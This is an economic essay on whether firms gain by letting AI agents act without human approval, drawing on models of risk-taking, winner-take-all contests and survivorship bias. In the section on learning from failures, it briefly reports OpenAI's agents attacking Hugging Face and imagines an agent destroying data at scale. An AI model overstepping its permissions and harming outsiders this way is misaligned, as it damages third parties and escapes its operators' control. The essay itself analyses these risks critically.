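Suppose the first of 40 shops to try something has a 25% chance of gaining $200,000 and a 75% chance of losing $100,000. That shop can expect to lose $25,000, so a sensible owner won't try. The trade can expect to gain $1,925,000, because all 40 shops gain $200,000 each if the trial succeeds, while only the first loses money if it fails. With these gains and losses, the trial is worthwhile for the trade if the chance of success is above about 1.2%, but for the first shop only if it is above one in three.

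Even then, each owner may prefer to wait. At a 40% chance of success, going first is worth $20,000 on average. Suppose an owner waits for a rival's result and copies it if it succeeds, gaining only $180,000 because she starts later. Waiting is then worth $72,000 to her on average, as long as somebody else goes first. If every owner reasons this way, nobody goes first. Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris analysed this situation in *Strategic Experimentation* (1999), where players choose between a safe option and a risky one of unknown value, and everyone sees everyone's results. The players experiment less than would be best for the group, although a player may experiment partly in the hope that good results will encourage others to produce more information.

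On this view, a bold adopter that fails has still done something useful, and a market may have too few such firms. Business advice to wait follows the same logic. TechTarget's *What seeing AI as normal technology means for IT leaders* tells managers that firms that boast of being first often lose to those that learn from their mistakes, and cites Apple, whose iPhone overtook the BlackBerry. BlackBerry was early rather than reckless, but the example suggests why a firm might let others go first.

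Adam Thierer, whose book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) made the phrase popular, argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can show that they would do serious harm. Defenders of this policy reason roughly that nobody can list a technology's benefits and dangers in advance, so a regulator who demands proof of safety will block many good ideas along with the bad. They add that the public sees the harm from a bad experiment but not the benefit it would have had from one that never took place. In their view, most harms can be put right afterwards, and people will know better how to do so once they have seen what went wrong. The investor Marc Andreessen took the point about unseen benefits further in a 2023 manifesto, quoted in Crooked Timber's *The red flag (not that one)* (2026), writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives".

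Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) take a milder position in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but think a government needs a stronger justification to restrict a technology over expected harms than over harms that have already happened, especially if less restrictive measures would also work.

The free-rider argument is sound within its limits, but it justifies something much narrower than a general rush to broad autonomy. One reason is that it includes only the shops' own gains and losses. If a failed trial also does $3 million of damage to customers, the experiment's expected value to everyone combined falls from a gain of $1,925,000 to a loss of $325,000.

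Most of the benefit also comes from the first few trials. If all 40 shops drop their approvals at once, they can expect to lose $1 million between them, because nobody is left to wait for the result. Bold firms are useful to a trade when the firms around them are cautious and copy only what works. If those firms copy before the results are in, they lose the benefit of the experiment.

Trials are also slow to reveal rare disasters. An owner might think it equally likely that unsupervised refunds are harmless or that they carry a one-in-twenty chance of disaster each year. If she sees one shop allow them for a year without disaster, she should raise her estimate that they are harmless from 50% to only 51%. If she sees 20 shops do so, and their risks are independent, she should raise it to 74%. Everyday mistakes are much easier to learn about, since a shop with 1,000 requests a day will see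 plenty of them in a week.

The two sides therefore disagree about when firms copy. If bold firms run useful experiments, too few firms will volunteer to go first, and the rest will wait for results and adopt a corrected version. If risky winners mislead their rivals, too many firms will follow too early. The more guarded products that followed OpenClaw look like corrected versions. But they came from companies that sell agents, and they appeared within weeks, before anyone could have learned much about rare failures.

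### What a failure has to be like for others to learn from it

Both arguments assume that other firms learn from a failure. For that to happen, the failure must be visible, traceable to the practice that caused it, and survivable. The lesson must also spread faster than the practice.

Even a large failure can stay hidden until someone measures it. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests. Narayanan and Kapoor report that in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which meant a doctor already suspected sepsis. A hospital could have used the tool for a long time without noticing the failure, because the patients it missed looked like ordinary sepsis cases. Buyers of AI agents would find such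 failures no easier to detect. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper* that the industry lacks both good tools for measuring an agent's reliability and a good definition of reliability.

A victim may know that something went wrong without knowing who or what caused it. Hugging Face reported the July attack to the FBI and did not know who was behind it until OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). If OpenAI had not discovered this or had kept it quiet, the industry might have become more wary of hackers without learning anything about how to test agents.

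Even after the cause was known, one prominent response had little to do with restraint. Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to develop open tools for protecting software and agents. The alliance grew out of frustration that Hugging Face could not use the leading American models to defend itself and had turned to Chinese ones. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort for open-source models. Its members may have learned to defend themselves better against agents, but that is different from learning to give their own agents fewer permissions.

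Narayanan and Kapoor, who are otherwise optimistic, acknowledge that some failures are too large for anyone to learn from in time. They imagine an agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. Even if the company responsible later went out of business, that would be little comfort. They propose preventing any one firm from becoming so powerful, and they consider that concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident.

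Speed may be the hardest condition to meet. Suppose the number of shops that let agents pay refunds unsupervised doubles every three months, and it takes a year to discover and explain a serious failure. By then, 16 times as many shops would be using the practice as when the failure occurred. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that rapid adoption could leave regulators too little time to intervene, but said in 2025 that they had seen no such rush in consequential tasks, even where no regulation prevented it.

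British motoring shows that correction can be slow even when the harm is visible and easy to trace. Andreessen has compared resistance to AI with Britain's red flag laws, which required a man with a flag to walk ahead of a vehicle. Crooked Timber describes what happened after Parliament repealed them in 1896. Motorists largely ignored the speed limits that followed, and Britain scrapped those limits in 1931. In 1934 cars killed more than 7,000 people, about 70% of them pedestrians and cyclists, in a country where barely one household in ten owned a car. The next year the government introduced a 30-mile-an-hour limit in built-up areas, the police enforced it, and deaths fell by more than 10% in the first year. The cause of the deaths had been clear, but most of the victims were not the people who gained from driving fast, and the motorists had a powerful lobby.

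In the journalist Derek Thompson's summary, Narayanan and Kapoor see an early period of "safety chaos" as historically normal before regulation catches up. Whether risky adopters win depends heavily on how long that period lasts. A firm that grows large during it may have the money and lobbyists to prolong it.

The incidents of 2026 are a fairly favourable test of this argument, because the failures became public, investigators traced them, and the damage was small. Kapoor and Narayanan think this supports their expectation that agents will misbehave visibly before they can do serious harm. They also note that the public reaction was fierce, but AI as Normal Technology concedes that whether it will change how the companies behave "remains an open question".

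## Does a prize for coming first favour high-variance choices?

If careless firms are punished slowly, they have time to gamble, and a large prize for finishing first could give them a reason to. To come first, a firm has to beat every rival. A good average result rarely does that, so the firm may prefer a bet that usually loses but could put it first. The strength of this effect depends on how many rivals the firm has, how big the prize is and how often it must repeat the bet.

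### One hundred firms

Suppose 100 firms each start with a value of 1. Eighty are cautious and end at 1.10. The other 20 give their agents broad autonomy, and each of these firms independently has a 10% chance of ending at 8 and a 90% chance of ending at 0.2. Their expected final value is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.98 per firm, a 2% loss compared with the cautious firms' 10% gain.

A bold firm still probably finishes first. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so at least one succeeds 88% of the time. When that happens, the largest firm in the trade is a bold one, more than seven times the size of any cautious rival. But on average, 18 of the 20 bold firms lose four-fifths of their value.

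If tied firms draw lots for first place, the odds change with the number of bold firms as follows:

| Bold firms out of 100 | Chance that a bold firm finishes first | Chance for each bold firm | Chance for each cautious firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 41% | 8.2% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 65% | 6.5% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 88% | 4.4% | 0.15% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 2.0% | 0.01% |

As more firms turn bold, the winner is almost certain to be one of them, but each bold firm's chance of winning falls because it now competes mostly with other bold firms.

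The size of a success hardly affects who comes first. If a successful bold firm ended at 1.20 instead of 8, the average bold firm would end at 0.30, far worse than caution, but a bold firm would still finish first 88% of the time. If a successful bold firm ended at 12, the average would be 1.38, better than caution, and a bold firm would still finish first 88% of the time. So nobody can tell from the winner alone whether boldness does better than caution on average.

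Suppose that coming first brings an extra prize, such as a lasting hold on customers. A cautious firm that becomes the 21st bold firm gives up 0.12 times its starting value on average and raises its chance of finishing first from 0.15% to 4.2%. An owner who cares only about the average should switch if the prize is worth more than about 2.9 times the firm's starting value. A prize of 3 times the starting value is enough to support 21 bold firms, a prize of 6 times supports 49, and a prize of 12 times supports 99.

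The industry as a whole gains nothing from this switching, because one firm wins the same prize either way. With a prize of 12, each firm could expect 1.22 if all stayed cautious, but each bold firm can expect only 1.10 once 99 have switched.

### Why the winner comes from the upper tail

The organisation theorist James March studied this effect in firms generally. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, considers a "competition for primacy", in which a firm faces N rivals and only the best result counts. If F(x) is the chance that a single rival ends below x, and g is the probability density of the firm's own result, its chance of beating all the rivals is

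P* = ∫ F(x)^N g(x) dx

Raising to the power N turns a small difference in the chance of beating one rival into a large difference in the chance of beating all of them. With 100 rivals, a result that beats any one of them 90% of the time beats all of them only 0.003% of the time, while a result that beats any one of them 99% of the time beats all of them 37% of the time. The firm's ordinary results therefore add almost nothing to its chance of winning, even if they are good.

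March assumes that each firm's result follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and is independent of the others. A firm whose average is half a standard deviation below its rivals' but whose spread is one and a half times theirs would beat a single rival 39% of the time, while a firm identical to its rival would win 50% of the time. Against ten rivals, the riskier firm would come first about 10% of the time, slightly more than the 9% for an identical firm. Against 100, it would come first 2.7% of the time, compared with 1% for an identical firm. In March's model, the average becomes irrelevant as the number of rivals grows without limit.

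The same firm has about a 10% chance of finishing last among the 101, ten times its fair share. March points out that variability hurts when the aim is to avoid a low position. *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* gives a rule for contests with a fixed share of winners: a riskier choice is better when fewer than half the contestants win, and a safer one when more than half do. A shop that only has to avoid being among the worst tenth of its trade should therefore keep its approvals, even if a company selling agents to thousands of shops has reason to take more risk.

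A wide spread of outcomes doesn't help a firm finish first if it comes almost entirely from possible losses, as at the refund desk. March makes the general point that for asymmetric distributions, the chance of finishing first depends increasingly on the upper tail.

New technology does not always widen the spread of results. March wrote in 1991 that computers often made decisions more reliable without improving them much on average, which could lower a firm's chance of finishing first. An agent that handles every case competently and identically might also lower that chance. But March expected a technology to increase variability while it was unfamiliar, as broad autonomy for agents still is to most firms.

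March also considers firms that can choose how widely their results vary. Weaker firms give up some average performance for a better chance of an exceptional result, which forces stronger rivals to do the same. Average performance then no longer matters in the competition.

### When selection favours gamblers

Economists had long conjectured that only risk-takers would survive winner-take-all contests. Dekel and Scotchmer (1999) tested this mathematically in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games* and found that it holds only under certain conditions. They had in mind animals such as elephant seals, where a few males father most of the young.

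In the first model, players in a very large population each inherit a fixed gamble and compete in random groups. The player with the best result in each group leaves as many offspring as the group has members, and the others leave none. Suppose the groups are pairs, and one type of player always gets 1, while the other gets 2.5 a third of the time and 0.25 otherwise. Both types average 1, but the safe type wins two-thirds of the contests between them, so the gamblers die out.

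In groups of five, players who take the same gamble win more than their share whatever the mix of players, and the safe players die out instead. But in groups of any size, some gambles have too small a chance of success to spread.

In large enough groups, selection favours gambles with what Dekel and Scotchmer call tail dominance. One gamble tail-dominates another if, for some threshold, it is more likely to exceed that threshold and at least as likely to exceed every higher level. Selection can favour such a gamble even if it does much worse below the threshold, because results that low almost never win.

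The case for risk-taking weakens when the whole population competes in a single contest. Suppose gamble A gives 1 or 2 with equal probability, and gamble B gives 0 or 2. A is never worse than B. But in a large population the winner nearly always has a 2, which either gamble can produce, so A's better low result almost never matters, and the types that choose A and B take turns dominating. A risky type prevails most of the time in this setting if it can reach higher results than the safe type ever can. Dekel and Scotchmer prove this for a large population in which mutations are rare.

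The 100 firms meet this stricter condition because no cautious firm can reach 8. A single cautious firm among 99 bold ones would finish first only if all 99 failed, which happens about once in 34,000 contests. If every firm adopted the winner's practice after each contest, the firms would almost always be bold.

In these models, coming second means extinction, whereas a cautious firm that comes second in business usually keeps its customers and its methods. The models are therefore a good guide to how broad autonomy spreads only if firms copy just the winner, or if the winner takes nearly the whole market.

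### Firms that can choose their risk

Gross and Bergstrom (2025), in *How competition propels scientific risk-taking*, model a contest in which scientists choose between safe projects with modest payoffs and risky ones that would be more valuable if they worked. Prizes go to the most valuable successes. If everyone chose the same project, any one scientist could do better by picking a slightly riskier one, which would beat all the others whenever it succeeded. With a very large number of contestants and prizes for a quarter of them, the incentive to take more risk disappears only when everyone picks projects that succeed a quarter of the time.

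Even slight competition encourages risky choices. When there are prizes for all but one contestant, most still choose projects that are less likely to succeed than the share of prizes would suggest.

Firms can usually decline to compete for first place, so the optional version of the contest is closer to their situation. Here any successful project earns 1, and a prize adds β. Let φ be the number of prizes as a share of all the scientists. If φ(1 + β) is below 1, then in a very large field:

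Share who compete for a prize = φ(1 + β)

Chance of success each competitor chooses = 1/(1 + β)

A bigger prize draws more scientists into competing and leads each competitor to choose a riskier project. With prizes for a quarter of the field, raising β from 1 to 2 increases the share of scientists who compete from half to three-quarters and lowers their projects' success rate from a half to a third.

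The result depends on judges being able to tell a brilliant success from an ordinary one. As their judgement becomes noisier, the reason to take risks weakens, and it disappears if they rank successes at random. If customers can't tell an outstanding agent from an adequate one, a firm gains little by gambling on the outstanding one.

In a longer race, firms have another reason to vary their risk, because they can see who is ahead. In Cabral's *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (2003), firms choose between a safe and a risky research method. Under certain conditions, the leader chooses the safe method and the laggard chooses the risky one because it has little left to lose. *Go for Broke or Play it Safe*, by Anderson and Cabral, reaches a similar result for two patient players whose choices affect the variance but not the average, and gives a condition under which both take risks.

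OpenClaw and its more guarded successors loosely fit this pattern, since Nvidia and Meta had far more to lose than a lone programmer. But a leader cannot always avoid risk. Rtischev describes work by Aron and Lazear in which a trailing firm leaves a market to develop a risky substitute, and the leader then feels compelled to follow.

The pattern also has exceptions. In a two-person contest that Gross and Bergstrom borrow from older work, the more skilled researcher picks the riskier project because she is more likely to succeed at it. *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards (2024)* cites Taylor's (2003) result that, in mutual funds with interim reviews, leading managers take more risk and trailing ones take less. It is therefore a guess that the boldest users of agents will be struggling firms.

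Theorists disagree about whether a large prize also reduces contestants' effort. *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* also cites Hvide (2002), whose model predicts that contestants in a winner-take-all tournament will take the greatest possible risk and make no effort. In *Choosing Your Own Luck*, Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025) let players choose both their effort and the distribution of their luck, and find that under a wide variety of costs, players make the most effort when the winner takes the whole prize. If they are right, a firm chasing first place may work hard to improve its agents and still remove the approvals.

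People often take less risk than these models predict. In *The Risk of Caution*, Carson, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2020) asked 191 business and finance students to fund hypothetical research projects. The top 10% of scorers won $100, the top quarter won at least $25, and the rest received only a participation fee. A student had nothing to lose by picking the more variable of two projects with the same average rating, but students picked the less variable one 75% of the time. When the experimenters displayed the variance next to each project, students avoided high-variance projects even more, and most would accept a lower average rating to do so.

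The stakes were small, and a manager with share options may behave differently. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a prize for the top performers doesn't automatically make people gamble. But even if only a quarter of the 100 firms were bold, a bold firm would finish first 93% of the time. In the experiment, too, the students who liked risk did better on average.

### When firms have to repeat the bet

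So far, each firm has gambled once. A firm that keeps its agents unsupervised takes the gamble again every year, and each result multiplies what the previous one left. Over many rounds, the typical firm's fate therefore depends on the average logarithm of its growth:

Bold: 0.1 × ln 8 + 0.9 × ln 0.2 ≈ −1.24 per round

Cautious: ln 1.10 ≈ +0.10 per round

After ten rounds, a cautious firm has grown to 2.59. A bold firm with the expected one success and nine failures has shrunk to about 0.000004. The average over all bold firms is 0.82, but almost all of that comes from a tiny number of firms with several successes.

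The chance that one of the 20 bold firms leads is even higher after two rounds than after one. It reaches 98.5%, because one success more than makes up for one failure (8 × 0.2 = 1.6). It then falls to 16% after five rounds, 3% after ten and about one in 7,000 after 20. Someone who judged the practice after two years would therefore reach the opposite conclusion from someone who waited ten.

A bold strategy therefore wins in the long run only if one success ends the contest, or if the firm turns cautious once it has succeeded. A firm that reaches 8 in the first round and then grows by 10% in each of the next nine ends at 18.9, more than seven times the size of its cautious rivals. *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* similarly recommends that a contestant maximise variability in a weak position and minimise it in a strong one.

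Successful firms may not follow this advice. An owner who thinks unsupervised agents made her rich has a strong reason to keep them unsupervised. Restoring approvals may also be hard if the firm has dismissed the clerks who gave them.

An industry can also have a bold leader year after year even if no firm keeps succeeding with bold choices. If investors fund 20 new bold firms each year, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds in its first year. The repeated-rounds argument explains why individual firms that gamble disappear, but it doesn't guarantee that the industry will run out of such firms.

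### When every bold firm uses the same AI model

The 88% figure depends on the bold firms succeeding or failing independently of one another. That would be a strange assumption if they all used the same AI model, since a flaw in the model could harm them all at once.

In the extreme case, all 20 bold firms succeed or fail together. Each still averages 0.98, but the chance that one of them finishes first falls from 88% to 10%. If they draw lots when they succeed, each has a 0.5% chance of coming first, compared with 1.1% for each cautious firm. No prize for first place could then make boldness worthwhile. With fewer than ten bold firms, being bold would still improve a firm's chance of winning, because fewer firms would share the 10% chance.

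A weaker link between the firms makes much less difference. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a flaw in the model makes all the bold firms fail, and otherwise each has an independent 12.5% chance of success, so each firm's overall chance of success is still 10%. A bold firm then finishes first 74% of the time. A shared model protects cautious firms from being overtaken only if it largely determines success as well as failure, but a firm's success with an agent also depends on its own data, customers and staff.

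Firms may also try to avoid succeeding or failing together with a rival. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models two firms that choose between two research paths, where firms on the same path get the same result. The leader wants to copy the laggard, because a shared result preserves its lead. The laggard wants a different path, even a slightly less promising one, because it can catch up only if the results differ. A trailing firm might therefore choose a weaker AI model simply because the leader doesn't use it.

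Cabral's result holds when the leader is far ahead and the two paths are almost equally good. If one is much better, both firms take it, which may be why firms that want the best AI model end up with the same one. Cabral also suspects that the strategy becomes more complicated with more than two firms. *Analysis of a Poisson-picking symmetric winners-take-all game with randomized payoffs (2019)* finds that being the only winner becomes more valuable as the number of players grows, although the extra pressure to choose differently eventually fades.

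### When autonomy also raises the average

The example assumes that boldness is a bad bet. Broad autonomy might instead be a good bet with highly variable results, and a firm would then not need a prize for first place to adopt it. *Hail Mary Pass (2023)* models a winner-takes-all race between two players in which the risky move can change the average result as well as the variance. When the move's return is high enough, both players take it because it is a worthwhile investment.

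Mandler (2017) goes further, arguing that riskiness is an inherent advantage of new technologies because more risk raises expected output. The argument is most plausible where firms can expand what works and quickly abandon what doesn't. Risk helps much less if a failure destroys the firm or its customers' savings.

How much a firm loses in a failure turns out to be decisive. Keep the 10% chance of reaching 8 and change only what a failed firm has left:

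- Below 0.33, boldness is worse than caution on average.
- Between 0.33 and 0.88, it is better on average, but a firm that repeats the bet falls behind in the long run.
- Above 0.88, it is better on both measures.

The middle range is large, and managers could easily misjudge it. A firm in that range could correctly calculate that unsupervised agents raise its expected profit and still be heading for ruin if it keeps using them. Spending limits and reversible actions could protect the firm by making failures smaller, even if they didn't make successes more common.

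A firm can also stake only part of its capital. If success multiplies the stake by 12 and failure multiplies it by 0.2, the average multiple is 1.38, but a firm that stakes everything in every round still shrinks in the long run. Long-run growth is highest when the firm stakes about 3% of its capital each time, which raises growth from 10% to about 10.4% a round. A firm could do this by letting agents act freely in one small branch and keeping approvals everywhere else. The branch has to be separate, because an agent that can reach the whole firm's customer records puts more than 3% at stake.

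### What would settle which case holds

A researcher would need to follow every firm that adopted agents at a given time, including those that later closed. She would record which actions each firm's agents could take without approval and when that changed. Otherwise, a firm that gambled once and then turned cautious would count as a bold success. She would also need each firm's yearly profits and external costs. She would need to know which AI model each firm used as well, because firms with the same model may fail together.

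In the 100-firm example, a handful of bold firms would be enough to show that the typical one does badly. But their results vary so much that you would need about 1,500 of them for the 0.12 gap in average results to reach two standard errors, the usual rough test for ruling out chance. A survey of 20 or 50 firms could not show whether such a bet was good or bad on average, and one very large success in the sample could reverse its conclusion.

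The researcher would also have to measure what first place is worth, perhaps by comparing the leading firm's profits with those of rivals that performed almost as well. If the gap is small, firms have little reason to accept a lower average result in exchange for a wider spread of results. If it is large, she would still need several years of data to see whether the early winners kept taking risks and whether they stayed ahead.

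## Do firms copy the winners and overlook the failures?

A manager considering whether to copy a bold rival has much worse information than a researcher who follows every firm from the start. The manager sees only the firms that are still in business, hears most about those that are doing well, and may not know how many others tried the same thing. As a result, she can mistake a bad bet for a good one even if she reasons carefully.

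### How missing failures change the average

Suppose 100 firms make the bet from the earlier example, in which one bold firm in ten grows from 1 to 8 and the rest shrink to 0.2. If the results match the odds exactly, ten firms end at 8 and 90 at 0.2, for an average of 0.98. Cautious firms end at 1.10. Now suppose 60 of the failures disappear from view. The average of the 40 firms still visible is:

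(10 × 8 + 30 × 0.2) / 40 = 2.15

Bold firms now appear to earn almost twice as much as cautious ones. Overlooking only 14 of the 90 failures is enough to make bold firms look better than cautious ones.

This error, called *undersampling of failure*, is misjudging a practice because the firms that failed with it are no longer visible. Krakovsky (2004) describes research on it by Jerker Denrell, then at Stanford's business school. Denrell argues that firms with risky strategies tend to do very well or very badly, while conservative firms end up in the middle. Anyone who studies only successful firms will therefore find that risk-taking is associated with success, even if it doesn't improve the average firm's results. The idea came to him at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker praised their persistence and their ability to win support for projects that others doubted.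 Denrell thought a founder would need the same qualities "in order to fail spectacularly".

Krakovsky notes that a failed firm may disappear from the record by changing its approach, even if it doesn't close. Suppose there are also 100 cautious firms, and the 60 missing bold firms survived by restoring human approval. An observer who sorts firms by their current settings will count those 60 as cautious. Their poor results under the bold practice then lower the average for caution from 1.10 to 0.76, while the average for boldness rises to 2.15.

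The manager could correct for this if she knew how many firms had started. Suppose 100 firms started and 40 are still visible. For boldness to do as well as caution, the missing 60 would have to average 0.40, but the failures she can see have only 0.2 left. She will rarely know how many started, though, because nobody records when each shop stops approving refunds.

Some experts on "best practices" told Denrell that "we haven't looked at failures, but that's because we're interested in success!" Even full data would not remove every error. Denrell told Krakovsky that people call a decision visionary if it turned out well and reckless if it turned out badly, even when the behaviour was essentially the same.

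A risky practice can still be worth copying even when managers overlook the failures. If the successful firms had ended at 12 instead of 8, the true average would be 1.38 and the visible average 3.15. The manager would overestimate the advantage, but she would still be right to copy the practice if she cared only about the average.

### Why the top performer may be a poor model

Denrell and Liu (2012) argue in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* that leading firms are often not the most able. If so, copying them is more dangerous. In their model, which Liu and Tsay (2023) explain in *A normative theory of luck*, results depend on merit and on how strongly early success feeds later success, and performers differ less in merit than in the strength of that feedback. The top performers therefore tend to be those whose early luck was magnified,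 and the "second best" have the highest expected merit and future performance.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Half of all firms are able and have a 60% chance of success in a quarter, while the others have a 40% chance. Half of each group sells in a steady market, where earlier results don't affect later ones. The other half sells in a market where each firm's first-quarter result repeats in every later quarter.

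After ten quarters, a firm with eight successes has a 92% chance of being able, compared with only 60% for a firm with ten. Eight successes can come only from the steady market, where they take skill. Nearly every perfect record comes from the other market, where one good quarter is enough to produce one. Likewise, a firm with no successes has a 40% chance of being able, compared with 8% for a firm with two.

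Liu and Tsay cite some evidence from pop music, an analysis of 8,297 acts on the American Billboard chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 were predicted to peak at only about 40 to 45, on average, with their next single. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted position for their next single.

Liu and Tsay found a different pattern in academic papers, where merit dipped among moderately highly cited work rather than at the very top. Copying whoever comes second would therefore be a mistake as a general rule. They also accept that copying the most successful is often sensible, since the winners may be both luckier and better. Copying them is riskiest where success leads to more success, as it does in a winner-take-most market.

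Successful forecasters can mislead in a similar way. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event, such as a huge hit, may indicate poor judgement. For example, a consultant who says that every new tool will transform business will be right about the one that does, despite being wrong about all the others.

### Copying in proportion to the difference

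A firm that can't estimate averages can still copy more safely. In *Why imitate, and if so, how?*, Schlag (1998) studied individuals with limited memory who repeatedly choose between actions with uncertain payoffs. Each sees what one other individual did and earned. Schlag looked for rules that raise expected payoffs whatever the odds behind each action. Under the best rule, an individual who sees someone earn more copies them with a probability proportional to the difference in earnings.

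In the earlier trade of 20 bold and 80 cautious firms, if every firm copied the best performer, they would all become bold 88% of the time, because they would be ignoring the 18 or so bold firms that did badly.

Another simple rule is to copy anyone who did better, by whatever margin, which works for only some bets. The table shows what happens when each firm looks at one randomly chosen firm from the other group. The "rare success" bet is the one above. The "rare disaster" bet is the refund desk, where a bold shop gains $200,000 over a cautious one in 19 years out of 20 and loses $5 million in the remaining year. The proportional rule divides the difference in results by 8 for the first bet and by $5 million for the second, so that no probability exceeds 100%.

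| Bet and rule | Cautious firms that turn bold | Bold firms that turn cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Rare success, copy anyone who did better | 10% | 90% |
| Rare success, copy in proportion | 8.6% | 10.1% |
| Rare disaster, copy anyone who did better | 95% | 5% |
| Rare disaster, copy in proportion | 3.8% | 5.0% |

Both bets are worse than caution on average. If firms copy anyone who did better, the refund desk's bet spreads rapidly, because firms switch as readily over a $200,000 gain as over a $5 million loss. Firms move slowly towards caution in both cases when they copy others in proportion to how much better those others did.

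The reason is visible in the algebra. Let b be the bold share of firms, y a bold firm's result, x a cautious firm's result and σ the scaling factor. If every firm observes one other firm at random, then:

Expected change in b = b(1 − b) × σ × [E(y) − E(x)]

The large, rare differences and the small, common ones add up to the difference between the two averages. The industry therefore moves, on average, towards the better bet, although chance can push it the wrong way in any one round.

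Few managers would decide by flipping a weighted coin, but if firms looked at a fair sample of rivals and reacted more strongly to large differences than to small ones, their industry would behave roughly as if they did. The sample has to be fair because, if 60 of the 100 bold firms have vanished, firms following the rule compare 2.15 with 1.10 and move towards boldness. The rule also leaves out customers' losses.

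### What people copied in experiments

Theo Offerman and Andrew Schotter gave people a risky decision in which luck affected the result. Before deciding, participants could look at others who had already faced the same problem, ranked by success. The working paper, *Imitation and luck* (2007), reports that participants mostly chose to look at and imitate "lucky risk seekers", although other people's results would have helped them work out the answer.

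Their second experiment used a takeover game. In its standard form, a company is worth anything from 0 to 100 to its owner and 50% more to the buyer, but only the owner knows the value. If the buyer bids 60, the owner sells only when the company is worth 60 or less to him. On average, it is then worth 30 to him and 45 to the buyer, who therefore loses 15 per purchase. A third of purchases still make a profit, and someone who copies the luckiest buyer, who makes 30, will bid too much.

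Copying the winners made this overbidding worse, but it helped in another version of the game, where players usually bid too little. Copying could therefore be useful in an industry where firms are too timid to try agents. The published version, *Imitation and luck* (2009), concludes that imitating the best describes behaviour well across the tasks but wasn't optimal in any of them.

Van Tilburg and Mahadevan (2019), in *When Imitating Successful Others Fails*, removed any doubt about whether the risky option was worth copying. They asked 96 Americans to choose six times between a certain $1.10 and a 50% chance of $2. The gamble is worth $1 on average, so each risky choice costs ten cents. Everyone knew the odds. Before choosing, each person saw the record of one supposed earlier participant:

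| Record shown | Risky choices in that record | Amount earned | Viewers' own risky choices, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most successful | 5 | $11.10 | 2.56 |
| Average | 2 | $6.40 | 1.59 |
| Least successful | 5 | $1.10 | 1.33 |

In one experiment, the most and least successful people had made the same choices and differed only in luck, but participants who saw the most successful person took almost twice as many risks. The extra risks cost them about 12 cents on average, and only one participant, chosen at random, received the winnings. People may copy less readily when their company's money is at stake.

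In a second experiment, 98 people could choose whose record to see. Only 11% chose the least successful person, and 33% chose the most successful. But 56% chose the average one, which doesn't fit the idea that people look only at winners. Those who looked at the winner then made 3.22 risky choices on average, compared with 1.89 in a group that saw nobody's record. People who already liked risk may have preferred to look at the winner, which could explain some of that gap. The first experiment doesn't have this problem, because van Tilburg and Mahadevan assigned the records at random.

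Competition seems to strengthen the effect. In experiments by Brookins and his co-authors, people who saw both their peers' strategies and their results took more risk when rewards depended on relative performance, but not when rewards were non-competitive. When they saw only the strategies, there was no evidence that they imitated one another. Participants also took more risk as the gap between their score and their peers' scores grew. This looks more like a trailing firm's gamble than learning from a winner.

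These results come from people making small bets in laboratories or online. Mohlin, Ostling and Wang note that the evidence for learning by imitation in games comes almost exclusively from laboratory experiments, because imitation is hard to distinguish from other kinds of learning outside the lab. Firms also have committees, lawyers and more time to decide, which may correct some mistakes and reinforce others.

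### When it makes sense to follow the crowd

A firm may follow others even when it isn't misled by their luck. Suppose 40 shop owners decide one after another whether to drop approvals, before anyone knows the results. Each owner has run a private trial that gives the right answer two-thirds of the time, and can see earlier owners' decisions but not their trial results. An owner whose evidence is evenly balanced follows her own trial.

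If the first two owners adopt, the third can infer that both had good trials. Even if her own trial went badly, the practice is still 67% likely to work given two good trials and one bad one, so she adopts. The fourth owner learns nothing from her decision, because she would have adopted either way. He is therefore in the same position she was and adopts whatever his own trial shows, as does everyone after him. Economists call this an *informational cascade*.

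If the practice is bad, there is a 20% chance that the owners end up in a cascade of adoption, where forty adopters may look like overwhelming evidence even though their decisions rest on two trials. Each owner still does better by following the others than by relying on her own trial, which would be wrong a third of the time. But if all 40 had pooled their trials and followed the majority, they would have been wrong less than 2% of the time.

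A few published results could also be enough to change such a crowd's mind, because it is acting on so little evidence. An owner who has watched a rival grow rich may be harder to persuade.

Managers can also have personal reasons to follow. A manager who keeps approvals while every competitor drops them will have to explain herself if the firm falls behind. If she drops them too and something goes wrong, she can point out that her competitors made the same decision. Dropping them protects her job but not the firm, and it gives the next manager another firm to cite.

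### Whether firms copy AI practices this way

The best-known example of apparent copying is the "AI-first" memo. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, published a memo in which he told employees that using AI was a basic expectation. Teams would have to show why AI couldn't do the work before asking for more staff. Three weeks later Luis von Ahn, chief executive of the language-learning company Duolingo, announced that his company would be "AI-first" and set a similar condition for hiring.

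The resemblance suggests that Duolingo borrowed from Shopify, but both companies could have been reacting to the same improvements in AI models. Von Ahn's memo compared the decision to Duolingo's own early bet on mobile phones. Executives' stated motives are weak evidence, since a chief executive has little reason to tell investors that she is copying someone. Both memos were also about how much employees used AI, which is different from letting agents act without approval.

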